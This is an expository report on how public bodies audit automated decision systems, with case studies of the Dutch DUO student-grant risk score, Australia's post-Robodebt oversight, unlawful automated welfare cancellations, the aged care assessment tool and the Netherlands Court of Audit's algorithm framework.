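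The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for mistakes by the officials who decide them again. If those officials wrongly marked just 1% of the correct decisions as errors, about 10 of the 20 errors would be their mistakes rather than the system's. The estimate also counts a two-euro error the same as a refusal that causes someone to lose their home, so the auditor should record how large each error was and whom it harmed.

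An auditor could not estimate the system's error rate from 50 complaints, even if 40 of them turned out to be justified. People who receive the right decision have less reason to complain, so the 80% error rate among complaints may not hold for all decisions. The total number of errors is also unknown, because the agency would receive 40 justified complaints whether it made 40 errors and everyone affected complained, or made 4,000 errors and one person in a hundred complained. Complaints are still a good way to discover what kind of fault to look for.

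The sample has the opposite weakness, because the auditor can use it to estimate that 4,000 people received a wrong decision but can identify only 20 of them. To find the others, the auditor must determine what caused each error and then search all 200,000 records for the same circumstances. If 12 of the 20 errors came from the wrong four-week period, for example, a corrected program could recalculate every case and list everyone whose result changes. Errors from a misread payslip would be much harder to find.

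When a learned model predicts fraud, deciding the case a second time on paper may not be enough to check the prediction. Somebody has to investigate whether people really broke the rules, including people with low scores whom the agency would normally leave alone. If investigators check only people with high scores, the auditor learns how often the model raises a false alarm but not how much fraud it misses.

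### What a difference between groups can prove

Suppose the rent subsidy agency also uses a risk score to choose people for fraud checks. It checks 12% of applicants born abroad and 4% of other applicants. The first rate is three times the second, and the difference is 8 percentage points.

If the records are complete, this proves that the agency checked applicants born abroad three times as often, but not why. The cause may be the score, the officials who act on it, or a real difference in how often people break the rules. The result also does not establish whether the law allows the difference.

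A ratio can also exaggerate or hide a difference between rates. Rates of 12% and 4% have a ratio of 3, but so do rates of 0.3% and 0.1%, which differ by only 20 checks in every 10,000 people. If the agency reported the share of people it did not check, the first pair would become 88% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.92 would look harmless. The auditor should therefore publish the rates and the numbers of people along with any ratio.

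An auditor can also compare how often the checks found fraud in each group. If the agency found fraud in 10% of its checks on people born abroad and 30% of its checks on others, it was probably checking the first group on weaker grounds. But these figures leave out everyone the agency did not check. Checking a random sample of both groups avoids that problem. The Dutch data protection authority recommended in its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) that organisations consider building such a sample into fraud detection, to monitor discrimination and measure whether the algorithm works.

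Often the auditor cannot compare groups directly, because the agency does not record people's ethnicity or country of birth and privacy law restricts collecting such data. A statistics office may be able to link the agency's records to its own and release totals that do not identify anyone, as happened in the Dutch audit described below.

### Changes, security and monitoring

An audit covers the past, so the auditor also examines whether the agency can keep the system working correctly. The auditor needs a record of every software change, including who approved it and how it was tested, and a list of people who can alter the code or data. The auditor can use these to check that the version under test is the one that made the decisions, and that nobody could have changed a rule unnoticed. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the state's audit office, includes such controls in its framework for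 auditing algorithms.

An agency can have good controls and still apply a bad rule. The Dutch government's internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, examined the privacy controls around student grant checks in *Beheersing privacyaspecten proces uitwonendencontrole* (2023) and found that the controls needed improvement. This kind of audit examines how an agency manages its responsibilities. Measuring whom the agency checks, and how often, is a separate task.

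To monitor the system, the agency should keep a fixed set of test cases and run them after each change. It should also decide beforehand what would make it stop the system, such as an error rate above 1% in a monthly sample. A learned model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because rents rise and different people apply. Monitoring is misleading if it covers only what is easy to count, such as uptime, because a system that is always available can still refuse the wrong people.

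### The audit of DUO's fraud checks

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a risk score to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. The score was a simple rules-based system that gave students points for their type of education, their age and the distance between their registered address and their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents received more points. A total of 60 or more, out of a possible 180, counted as high risk.

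The score only helped DUO staff choose students from the list for a home visit. A contractor carried out the visits, and DUO then decided whether to reclaim money or impose a fine. In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. The minister stopped the selection process, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

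Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of two reports, tested whether the three characteristics predicted misuse. This was possible because DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, finding misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases. Age had no clear connection with misuse. Education had one in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent a basis for profiling. Only some of the distance bands had good support.

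DUO's targeted checks in 2014 and 2019 found misuse in 38.9% and 35.3% of cases, about ten times the rate in the random samples. These figures measure the whole process, including the choices of staff who looked at each student's housing situation, so they do not show how much the score contributed to the difference.

Algorithm Audit could not yet measure the effect on students with a migration background, because it had no data on their origins. The consultancy PwC, working for the education ministry, used postcode figures instead and found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than expected from the risk profile. On 1 March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

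Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then linked DUO's records to data on where students and their parents were born. It released group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for a population of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals to follow students through each stage. The table gives the share of students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The 2019 figure for all recipients is calculated from Algorithm Audit's other totals.

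| Group of students | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% | About 39% |
| High risk according to the score | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected by staff for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Visited, with misuse found | 86.3% | 75.8% |

In 2014 the score labelled students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. The disparity in the score came from education and distance from their parents' home. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but only 13.2% of university students, and they were more likely to live near their parents. They also tended to be older, which reduced the disparity slightly.

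The 2019 figures show why an audit should not test only the software. An auditor who looked only at the high-risk label might have cleared the system, even though staff selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The score labelled students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin, with a ratio of 0.9. One reason was that many students born outside Europe fell into an "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents.

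Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials had intended to discriminate. It suggested that the working instructions could explain part of the disparity, for example by exempting student houses from visits. Its research did not cover how the disparity in the manual selection arose.

In the same data, the totals for 2014 imply that visits led to a finding of misuse for about 60% of the students with a non-European background and about 17% of the others. Someone defending the checks could cite this difference, but staff had not chosen either group at random, and Algorithm Audit could not test whether the visits themselves were biased. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, a university news article, reports that DUO lost a quarter of the court cases and describes some of the evidence as extremely weak.

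The foundation concluded that it could not tell from the data whether misuse was really more common in one group, and that the random samples were too small to settle the question. A rate of 3.6% among 387 students is about 14 people, and 3.8% of 293 is about 11. Dividing these cases by background would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison.

Researchers connected with Algorithm Audit later tried to detect the disparity without data on origins. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used software that repeatedly splits a population into clusters to find groups that a system treats differently. They applied it to 2014 data on 214,599 students, holding back a fifth of it to test whether the differences were real. In one of the three clusters, the score had labelled 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and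 19% in the others. About 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

The method is useful when nobody will release sensitive data, but this was an easy test. The software sorted students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores, so it was likely to find the high-scoring combinations. The researchers still needed outside statistics to find out who those students were, and they acknowledged that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself. They also compared risk labels rather than errors, because DUO had established the true living situation of only 3,179 students.

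### From a disparity to a legal finding and compensation

In its first report, Algorithm Audit left open whether the checks were discriminatory because it considered that a legal question. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens answered it in a report published on 11 November 2024, which found a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that the authority found DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful. Students with a non-European background scored higher on the criteria, and the authority found no objective justification for using those criteria. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

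The technical findings mattered to this legal conclusion. EU law can allow a rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Catching false claims is a legitimate aim, but DUO could hardly show that age and education were necessary criteria when its own random samples did not reliably connect them with misuse.

The Overijssel district court reached a similar result in an individual case on 29 October 2024. It held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection was discriminatory, and annulled the decision because there was no other evidence. The education minister described the ruling in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). The minister expected other courts to agree and decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands from 2012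 to June 2023 that followed from the risk-based checks. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost just over €47 million, plus €14 million for administration.

In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the state was also liable for the harm these decisions had caused. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the offers:

- About 12,000 students who received a visit but no penalty can have €500.
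- About 10,000 students who had to pay a fine or return money can have €2,000 plus interest, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses.
- Up to 4,000 students whom DUO visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 have to come forward themselves, because DUO does not have complete records of them.

The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who really were living with their parents. The ministry accepts this because unlawful evidence cannot support a penalty, even if the student broke the rules, and other evidence can no longer be collected.

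DUO has selected students for checks at random since June 2023. It would like a new risk model, but Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO still lacks enough clean, reliable data from past checks to validate one. Larger random samples during the years of targeted checks would have helped expose the old model's weaknesses and given DUO data to test a replacement.

The legal review bodies had many chances to notice the problem. The three criteria had been public since 2012 and appeared in court judgments. Students with a non-European background made up between 79% and 85% of those who formally objected to DUO's decisions in the years studied, but their objections succeeded as often as anyone else's. The objection procedure could therefore look fair even though students had been selected unfairly.

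In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority complained that agencies were increasingly hiring private investigators to examine the government's own privacy violations. It acknowledged that this was sometimes a step forward and sometimes a result of its own limited capacity, but said that it often duplicated work and caused confusion about the right legal standard, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In DUO's case, however, the foundation supplied measurements that a legal argument alone could not have produced.

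### Errors against the specification and errors of law

An error against the specification occurs when a system does something other than what its written design requires. An error of law occurs when the design, or the way an agency uses it, breaks the law. An auditor who confuses the two can approve an unlawful system.

DUO's score could have passed even a perfect test of whether it followed its specification. Two students of the same age, in the same type of education and at the same distance from their parents would receive the same points, whatever their origins. If the auditor had compared only such pairs, it would have found no disparity in the scores. The legal problem lay in the choice of characteristics and in how staff used the result.

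A system can also depart from its specification and still treat people lawfully. Suppose the rent subsidy agency's manual calls for a document that the agency has no legal power to require, and a programming mistake prevents the system from asking for it. Applicants then get the treatment the law entitles them to, and fixing the bug would make the system unlawful.

The auditor therefore needs a legal answer before counting errors. In the rent subsidy example, suppose that 60 of the 1,000 applicants in the sample had student loans, which the system counted as income, and that each would have received a larger subsidy if the loan had not been counted. The officials who reassessed the cases followed the agency's manual and also counted the loans, so none of these 60 cases is among the 20 errors they found. If a court later held that a loan is not income under the Act, the sample would contain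 80 errors instead of 20. The estimated error rate would rise from 2% to 8%, or from 4,000 people to 16,000, even though the code and data had not changed.

A larger sample would not resolve this disagreement. The auditor could ask for a ruling first, or publish both figures and state which reading of the Act produces each. If the agency's lawyers settle the question privately before the count begins, the published error rate will depend on their opinion, and a reader who sees only "2%" cannot tell that it does.

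## Australia: legal and technical review without a standing technical auditor

In late 2026, Australia still had no federal body permanently responsible for testing automated decision systems, three years after the Robodebt royal commission suggested one. Recommendation 17.2 proposed creating a body, or widening the remit of an existing one, to audit the technical aspects and fairness of automated decisions.

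The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published 57 recommendations, most of which concern lawyers, policy officials and welfare staff. Under one, legal advice would accompany new policy proposals to Cabinet. Under another, Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, would record whom a compliance programme is meant to exclude and write that into the technical specification. Under recommendation 17.1, agencies would explain their automation in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Only recommendation 17.2 would give an outside body the continuing task of examining how the systems work.

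The recommendation left much open, including whether the body could stop a system or only report on it, and whether it could choose what to examine. It asked the government only to "consider" the idea, so when the government accepted the commission's recommendations in November 2023, some of them in principle, it did not commit to creating an auditor.

### What the government and parliament did next

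The government began with the legal framework in recommendation 17.1, on which the Attorney-General's Department consulted from late 2024. In his January 2025 submission to the department, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson objected that the consultation paper offered little on oversight. The department had called proper oversight critical to public trust, but the paper explored only one form of it, a requirement that agencies have their systems externally audited at regular intervals. It mentioned recommendation 17.2 in passing, as something for the government to consider later. Anderson wanted the framework to deal with external oversight bodies from the start.

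His objection is about who the auditor works for. An agency that hires a firm to audit its system chooses the firm, sets the question and receives the report. Even an excellent firm may never examine the part of the system that is hurting people, because nobody asked it to. An independent overseer can choose what to examine and publish its findings whether or not the agency likes them.

Anderson accepted agencies' internal audits as one way to scrutinise confidential business rules. He was less confident in compulsory risk assessments, which he regarded as a useful supplement but no guarantee of a meaningful safeguard.

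He also wanted the safeguards to cover administrative actions as well as formal decisions, partly because agencies can struggle to see all the effects of what they do. This would matter a great deal for what an auditor could examine. The Dutch student finance agency discriminated when it chose which students to visit, before it had decided anything about their grants. A framework limited to decisions could have left that selection out.

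Parliament has completed only one reform, an Act that has strengthened the Ombudsman's access to agencies' records since February 2025. It responds to another of the commission's recommendations. Investigators can now see more when they decide to investigate, but the Act did not set up an audit programme or a technical body. The commission had also wanted the Ombudsman to be able to refer matters to the new Administrative Review Tribunal, which would connect two legal reviewers that were not designed to test software.

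The federal government moved to regulate automated decisions in July 2026, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Two months later, the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on the framework while the government worked on its own bill, as reported in Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. Until some version becomes law, the framework gives nobody the power to inspect a system.

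Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions in government on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) calls it Australia's first mandatory, legislated framework for automation in government. According to the summary on OPAX, an agency using an automated system would have to assess the risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable, with stronger controls for high-risk uses. The bill would not itself authorise any automation, so an agency would still need authority from another Act. The Kyabram Free Press adds that humans could overrule the computer and that agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome.

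In her March 2026 policy paper, Chaney listed review and oversight among the framework's four parts and promised agencies minimal, risk-based compliance requirements. The duties in the OPAX summary would help an auditor, who could compare the agency's own risk assessment with what the system did. Because an agency's assessment of itself is not an audit, someone would still have to make that comparison.

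The bill is unlikely to pass because the government will probably not support it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) stated that the government had still not committed to any safeguards. That seems too harsh, since the government had a framework in consultation, but it fairly describes what a person with a wrong decision could rely on that month.

An agency can also fail to carry out a duty that parliament places on it. In 2022 parliament required the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to establish a Digital Protections Framework, but more than three years later the department had not done so. The Ombudsman made this public in August 2025, in an investigation of the system the department uses to penalise job seekers.

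### 964 cancelled payments

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, enforces the conditions attached to unemployment payments. Job seekers must complete activities such as attending appointments and looking for work. If they persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, their payments can be suspended, reduced or cancelled. The employment department and Services Australia run the framework, and much of it is automated.

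A law change in April 2022 required an official to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling their payment, but the automated system kept cancelling payments as before until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined these cancellations in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reports the Ombudsman's finding that the agencies had acted unlawfully under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) gives the number of cancellations as 964.

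Anderson thought the effect on these people was likely to be "profound, if not catastrophic". Both agencies accepted his seven recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). These included finding and correcting automation errors quickly, before they affect large numbers of people.

No outside overseer found this fault. The head of the department told the Ombudsman about a potential problem in December 2024, about 32 months after the law had changed. The small number of cancellations helps explain why nobody outside the department raised it earlier. There were 964 over 27 months, or about 36 a month nationwide. A job seeker who lost a payment after repeated penalties would probably have assumed that the rules required it, which would have been reasonable until April 2022.

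Random sampling would also have been a poor way to find it. Suppose the department made 500,000 penalty decisions of all kinds in those 27 months. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of the unlawful cancellations on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none.

A traceability check could have found the fault in an afternoon. In such a check, when parliament amends a provision, someone looks up the system rules that depend on it and checks whether the law still allows them. In this case, a lawyer would only have needed to learn that the system cancelled payments without waiting for an official. The check requires a record of which rules depend on which provisions.

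### The review that the department bought

The department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check the computer system against policy and business rules, and to check whether the rules in the code could be traced to the law, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. Deloitte found that the rules often could not be traced to the law. It also found software defects and a design based on the assumption that job seekers were not complying.

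The Ombudsman established that the agencies broke the law when they let the computer cancel payments. Deloitte's finding probably explains why they didn't notice. If nobody can trace a system's rules to the Act, it is hard to tell which rules an amendment affects, and the next amendment may cause the same problem elsewhere in the code.

Deloitte and the Ombudsman could not have done each other's work. Deloitte had no authority to declare a cancellation unlawful, and the department was free to disagree with anything Deloitte wrote. The Ombudsman could reach a legal finding about one provision without reading the program, but that finding is of little use in assessing the thousands of other steps in the system. The finding did not cover suspensions or reductions of payments.

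Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report attributed a nonexistent book to one of his colleagues, on a subject well outside her field. He found more invented references and a made-up quotation from the Federal Court's judgment in *Amato*, the case that ended Robodebt. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about $440,000. The department maintained that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

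That may well be right. An invented law book does not affect whether the code can be traced to the Act, and the findings on traceability rested mainly on the department's own system and documents. But outsiders could not check the code. Rudge needed only a library catalogue and the court's website to find the errors in the references, whereas to test whether Deloitte had traced a rule correctly, he would have needed the program, the specification and the table that linked them. Careless references seriously damage an auditor's credibility when readers have to take the technical findings on trust.

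The episode is also relevant to the consultation paper's idea of regular external audits. Here, a large firm audited a system that was already under investigation, and an academic reader found the errors after publication. A public auditor could make the same mistakes, but it could be required to publish its methods and keep its working papers for another auditor to inspect. A department might not include those requirements in a contract with a firm.

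Even a flawless traceability review would have left the effect on job seekers uncertain. The 964 cancellations were unlawful because nobody considered each person's circumstances. Some of those people might have lost their payments anyway if an official had considered their circumstances, and others would have had a good excuse. To learn how many, someone would have to go through the files and make the decisions the agencies failed to make. The Ombudsman planned a second report on whether the process was fair and reasonable, the role of employment service providers, and whether the agencies' plan for putting things right was adequate.

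### An assessment that the assessor cannot change

The Integrated Assessment Tool raises a harder problem because the law itself leaves out human judgement. Australia uses the tool to decide how much help older people receive under Support at Home, a programme that pays for care in people's own homes. The programme began in November 2025 with eight continuing funding levels, from about $11,000 to about $78,000 a year, so a mistake of one or two levels can determine whether someone has help every day.

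An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital form. The form combines 11 validated measures, which are standard questionnaires tested separately by researchers, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. A rules-based algorithm then assigns a funding level, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, an Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) note on a possible audit. A separate algorithm rates how urgently the person needs help, which determines their place in the queue. An assessor who thinks the result is plainly wrong has no legal power to replace it.

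Critics quoted by Aged Care Insite objected that the errors of the 11 measures compound when the tool combines them. A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. If each measure gave the right score 95% of the time, and the errors had nothing to do with one another, the chance that all 11 were right would be

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

so 43% of people would have at least one wrong score. That is not the same as 43% of people at the wrong funding level. Many small errors would leave the level unchanged, and some would cancel each other out. It does mean that separate evidence for each questionnaire cannot validate the combination. For that, experienced clinicians would have to assess a sample of people thoroughly and compare their conclusions with the tool's.

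The tool had drawn hundreds of complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups by April 2026, when the Ombudsman began investigating. Even an expert who had helped design the system was unhappy with it. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was examining the complaints rather than the algorithm, a distinction critics thought close to absurd. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the federal commissioners for human rights and age discrimination welcomed the investigation and stressed human oversight, transparency and a way to seek review.

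Other oversight bodies had also taken an interest in the tool. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed long waits, rising prices and flaws in the tool among the reasons a programme meant to keep people at home was often speeding up their decline. The audit office had the assessment system on its list of potential topics, but neither step involved testing the algorithm.

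### The Ombudsman's findings of October 2026

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered the tool unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had not adequately explained to the public how an assessor's answers turn into a result. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The tool applies rules that people wrote and can read, so it was opaque because the department had not been open about how it works.

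The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with either of the royal commission's recommendations on automation. The criticism seems fair for recommendation 17.1, since the department had the power to explain the tool and release its rules. It is harder to apply to recommendation 17.2, which the commission addressed to the Commonwealth as a whole, because a health department can have its own system audited but can hardly set up an auditor for the rest of the government.

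On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report appeared, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment. They would need every question, the score for each answer, the way the scores combine and the cut-off for each level, all for the version in use at the time of the assessment. With that information, a family could also check a result, but only to see whether the tool had followed its own rules.

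The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or measure how often people received a wrong one, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. The Ombudsman's findings are consistent with an error rate of either 1% or 10%. At 200,000 assessments a year, roughly the number in 2024–25, those rates would mean wrong results for 2,000 or 20,000 people.

Lack of access is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the office's stronger powers had been in force for 14 months when the investigation began. Even with access to the system, an ombudsman's staff cannot judge whether an 84-year-old with early dementia needs a higher level of care. That takes clinicians, a properly drawn sample and a good deal of money, and an investigation of administrative conduct can reach its conclusion without them.

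### The case for the tool, and for overriding it

The department's first defence was that it had tested the tool. It cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm for funding levels. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Also, if the department used the 2024–25 assessments to adjust the algorithm, it needs different cases to find out whether the adjusted algorithm works.

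The department also argued that a standard method is fairer to applicants because it allocates limited aged care money consistently. This argument deserves more weight than the tool's critics tend to give it. The government has awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments, and without a common method, two people with the same needs could get different amounts because different contractors assessed them. If assessors could raise a person's level out of sympathy, they would soon spend money meant for people still waiting. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting just to be assessed.

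Consistency is a limited defence, though, because a tool can consistently rank one kind of need too low. The algorithm also guarantees the same result only when the answers entered are the same. Two assessors might enter different answers for the same person, which the department could test by sending both of them.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials responsible substitute their own decisions where the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. In November, a Senate committee's interim report also called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

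Without such a law, an appeal may not help much either. In merits review, a tribunal normally has the same powers as the official whose decision it is reviewing. It could correct an answer the assessor entered wrongly and have the result recalculated. But if every answer was right and the result was still unsuitable, the tribunal would probably be no more able to change it than the assessor was.

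Each override would also give the department a record, which nobody has now, of what the tool had decided, what the official thought was right and why. If overrides clustered among people with dementia, say, or people who live alone, an auditor would know where to begin. Some overrides would be mistakes or kindnesses, so the override rate would not measure the tool's error rate. The department could start collecting this information without changing the law, by asking assessors, before they see the tool's result, to record the level they would choose.

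The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in parliament in the first half of that year. The independent review could fill the gap that the Ombudsman left if it measures how often the tool's results are wrong, as well as assessing whether its method is sensible in principle.

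### When the technical work began

In both cases the technical examination came late. The employment department's reviews followed its warning to the Ombudsman in December 2024, after the unlawful cancellations had stopped. The review of the aged care tool will report more than a year after the tool began setting people's funding. Each examination depended on a decision by a department or the government, and complaints or legal doubts had made that decision easy by the time it was taken.

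A body of the kind described in Recommendation 17.2 might not have done better. It would have had many systems to choose from and might not have noticed 36 cancellations a month. It would have had a clearer reason to examine the aged care tool, a new algorithm with no human override that was about to set the level of care for hundreds of thousands of older people. An auditor able to choose its own work could have asked for clinical test results before November 2025. The Ombudsman was asking about them nearly a year later, and the answer concerned an earlier version.

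## National audit offices that examine algorithms

An audit office already has most of what Australia's royal commission wanted for a new body. It has access to agencies' records, chooses its own subjects and reports to parliament. It also needs staff who understand computers, because it cannot vouch for a ministry's accounts without checking the systems that produce them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is a national audit office that examines algorithms. It is not a court of law and cannot overturn a decision. In *Why are we auditing algorithms?* (2020), the office announced its first audit of how algorithms affect society. It defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that a computer follows automatically. This definition covers every automated decision system and much other software, such as programs that predict how many people will ring a call centre.

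The Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry for the algorithms that most affected its decisions and services. According to its report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the ministries submitted 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically. The auditors could examine them all, whereas the judges in the SyRI case a year earlier had not seen the risk model. But the auditors also had an easier task, because no more than a tenth of the algorithms were complex and the ministries had chosen which ones to submit.

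Nearly every ministry admitted that it had no complete list of the algorithms it used, so it is hard to accept the office's conclusion that algorithms took decisions on their own only in simple administrative work that did not affect citizens. One of the office's own examples was a program that decided whether the owner of a listed house could have a grant. The following year, the office audited programs that could award pensions and housing benefit without an official's involvement.

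### The framework and its five perspectives

Ministries had general rules on privacy and information security but no standards written for algorithms. The office therefore built an audit framework from existing law, IT standards and research, and published it so that agencies could use it too. Auditors look at each algorithm from five perspectives:

| Perspective | What the auditor checks | Main source |
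|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Whether the algorithm has a clear purpose, a responsible person and proper agreements with suppliers | COBIT, a standard for managing IT |
| Model and data | How the agency built, tests and maintains the model, and whether the model or data could be biased | Machine-learning research and practice |
| Privacy | Whether the agency may use the personal data, and whether it collects more than it needs | The General Data Protection Regulation |
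| IT general controls | Who can enter the system or change the code, and whether the agency logs changes and keeps back-ups | An international security standard and its Dutch government equivalent |
| Ethics | Human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and openness | Guidelines from a European Commission expert group |

Auditors consider ethics as part of the other four perspectives and do not test it separately. Four of the office's staff, including Meijer-van Leijsen and Verhulst, described the work in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article for other audit offices. They wrote that the questions on model and data were the hardest to develop, because most of the innovation happens there. They recommended teams with a mix of skills, since an agency usually has several algorithms that different people use at different stages.

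The office tried the framework on three algorithms. One was a decision tree (a series of if-then questions) that recommended which applications to check, one detected unusual objects for inspectors, and one recognised faces at the entrance to a site or building. Two of the owners could not prove they had the IT risks under control. One had handed management to a contractor and the other to a shared government service, and each assumed the supplier had taken care of the risks.

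In one case, the agency had not kept the data the algorithm used, to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had treated people fairly. The office noted that independent auditors wanted a change in the law for complex algorithms. A smaller change might be enough. An agency could keep a random sample of past cases, with strict limits on access, and an auditor could use it to estimate an error rate.

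### The 2022 audit of nine algorithms

For its next audit, the office chose nine algorithms that were in use and had a large effect on people or businesses. It looked for cases where it thought something was likely to be wrong, and it wanted a range of policy areas and techniques. Because this was not a random sample, the results cannot be used to estimate how many government algorithms have similar faults. The results come from the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022):

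| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Can it decide without an official? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing agency | Assesses whether people are medically fit to drive | In some cases | Met the requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | No | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | No | Met the requirements |
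| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk in businesses' applications for Covid support | In some cases | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | In some cases | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for the state pension | In some cases | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
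| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Failed on several counts |
| Justice ministry's migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | No | Failed on several counts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No | Failed on several counts |

Of the nine algorithms, only the police system and the photograph checker were technically complex. Four could decide alone, and mostly did so in the applicant's favour. If an application met every condition, the computer approved it; otherwise, an official looked at it.

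The auditors answered the framework's questions for each algorithm and judged how much risk remained after the organisation's safeguards. They summarised the results under 12 headings, including monitoring, bias in the data, access to the system and back-ups. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high under any one heading, so the cause could range from a poorly kept list of passwords to nobody understanding the algorithm.

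Access control was the most common problem. Six organisations did not know whether access to the system and the ability to alter the algorithm were limited to staff who needed them. The office had been finding similar weaknesses in other government systems for years.

Some agencies also relied too much on error messages, assuming that a system was working if it reported no errors. They did not compare the cases that went into the algorithm with those that came out, which is how an auditor checks whether any were lost. An application may disappear between two databases without causing an error message.

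Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and some lacked the expertise to do so. The police had collected data on nationality that they did not need, although they left it out of the calculations. Their predictions used records of past crime, which may partly reflect where officers had looked for it. The government later told parliament that these records came mainly from reports by the public. This answers the concern well for burglary, which victims usually report, but less well for drug dealing, which the system also predicted and which police often discover themselves.

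The photograph checker was the clearest failure. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the checker's development and management without a clear agreement about the algorithm. The office did not know which characteristics the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. The auditors could not rule out that the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

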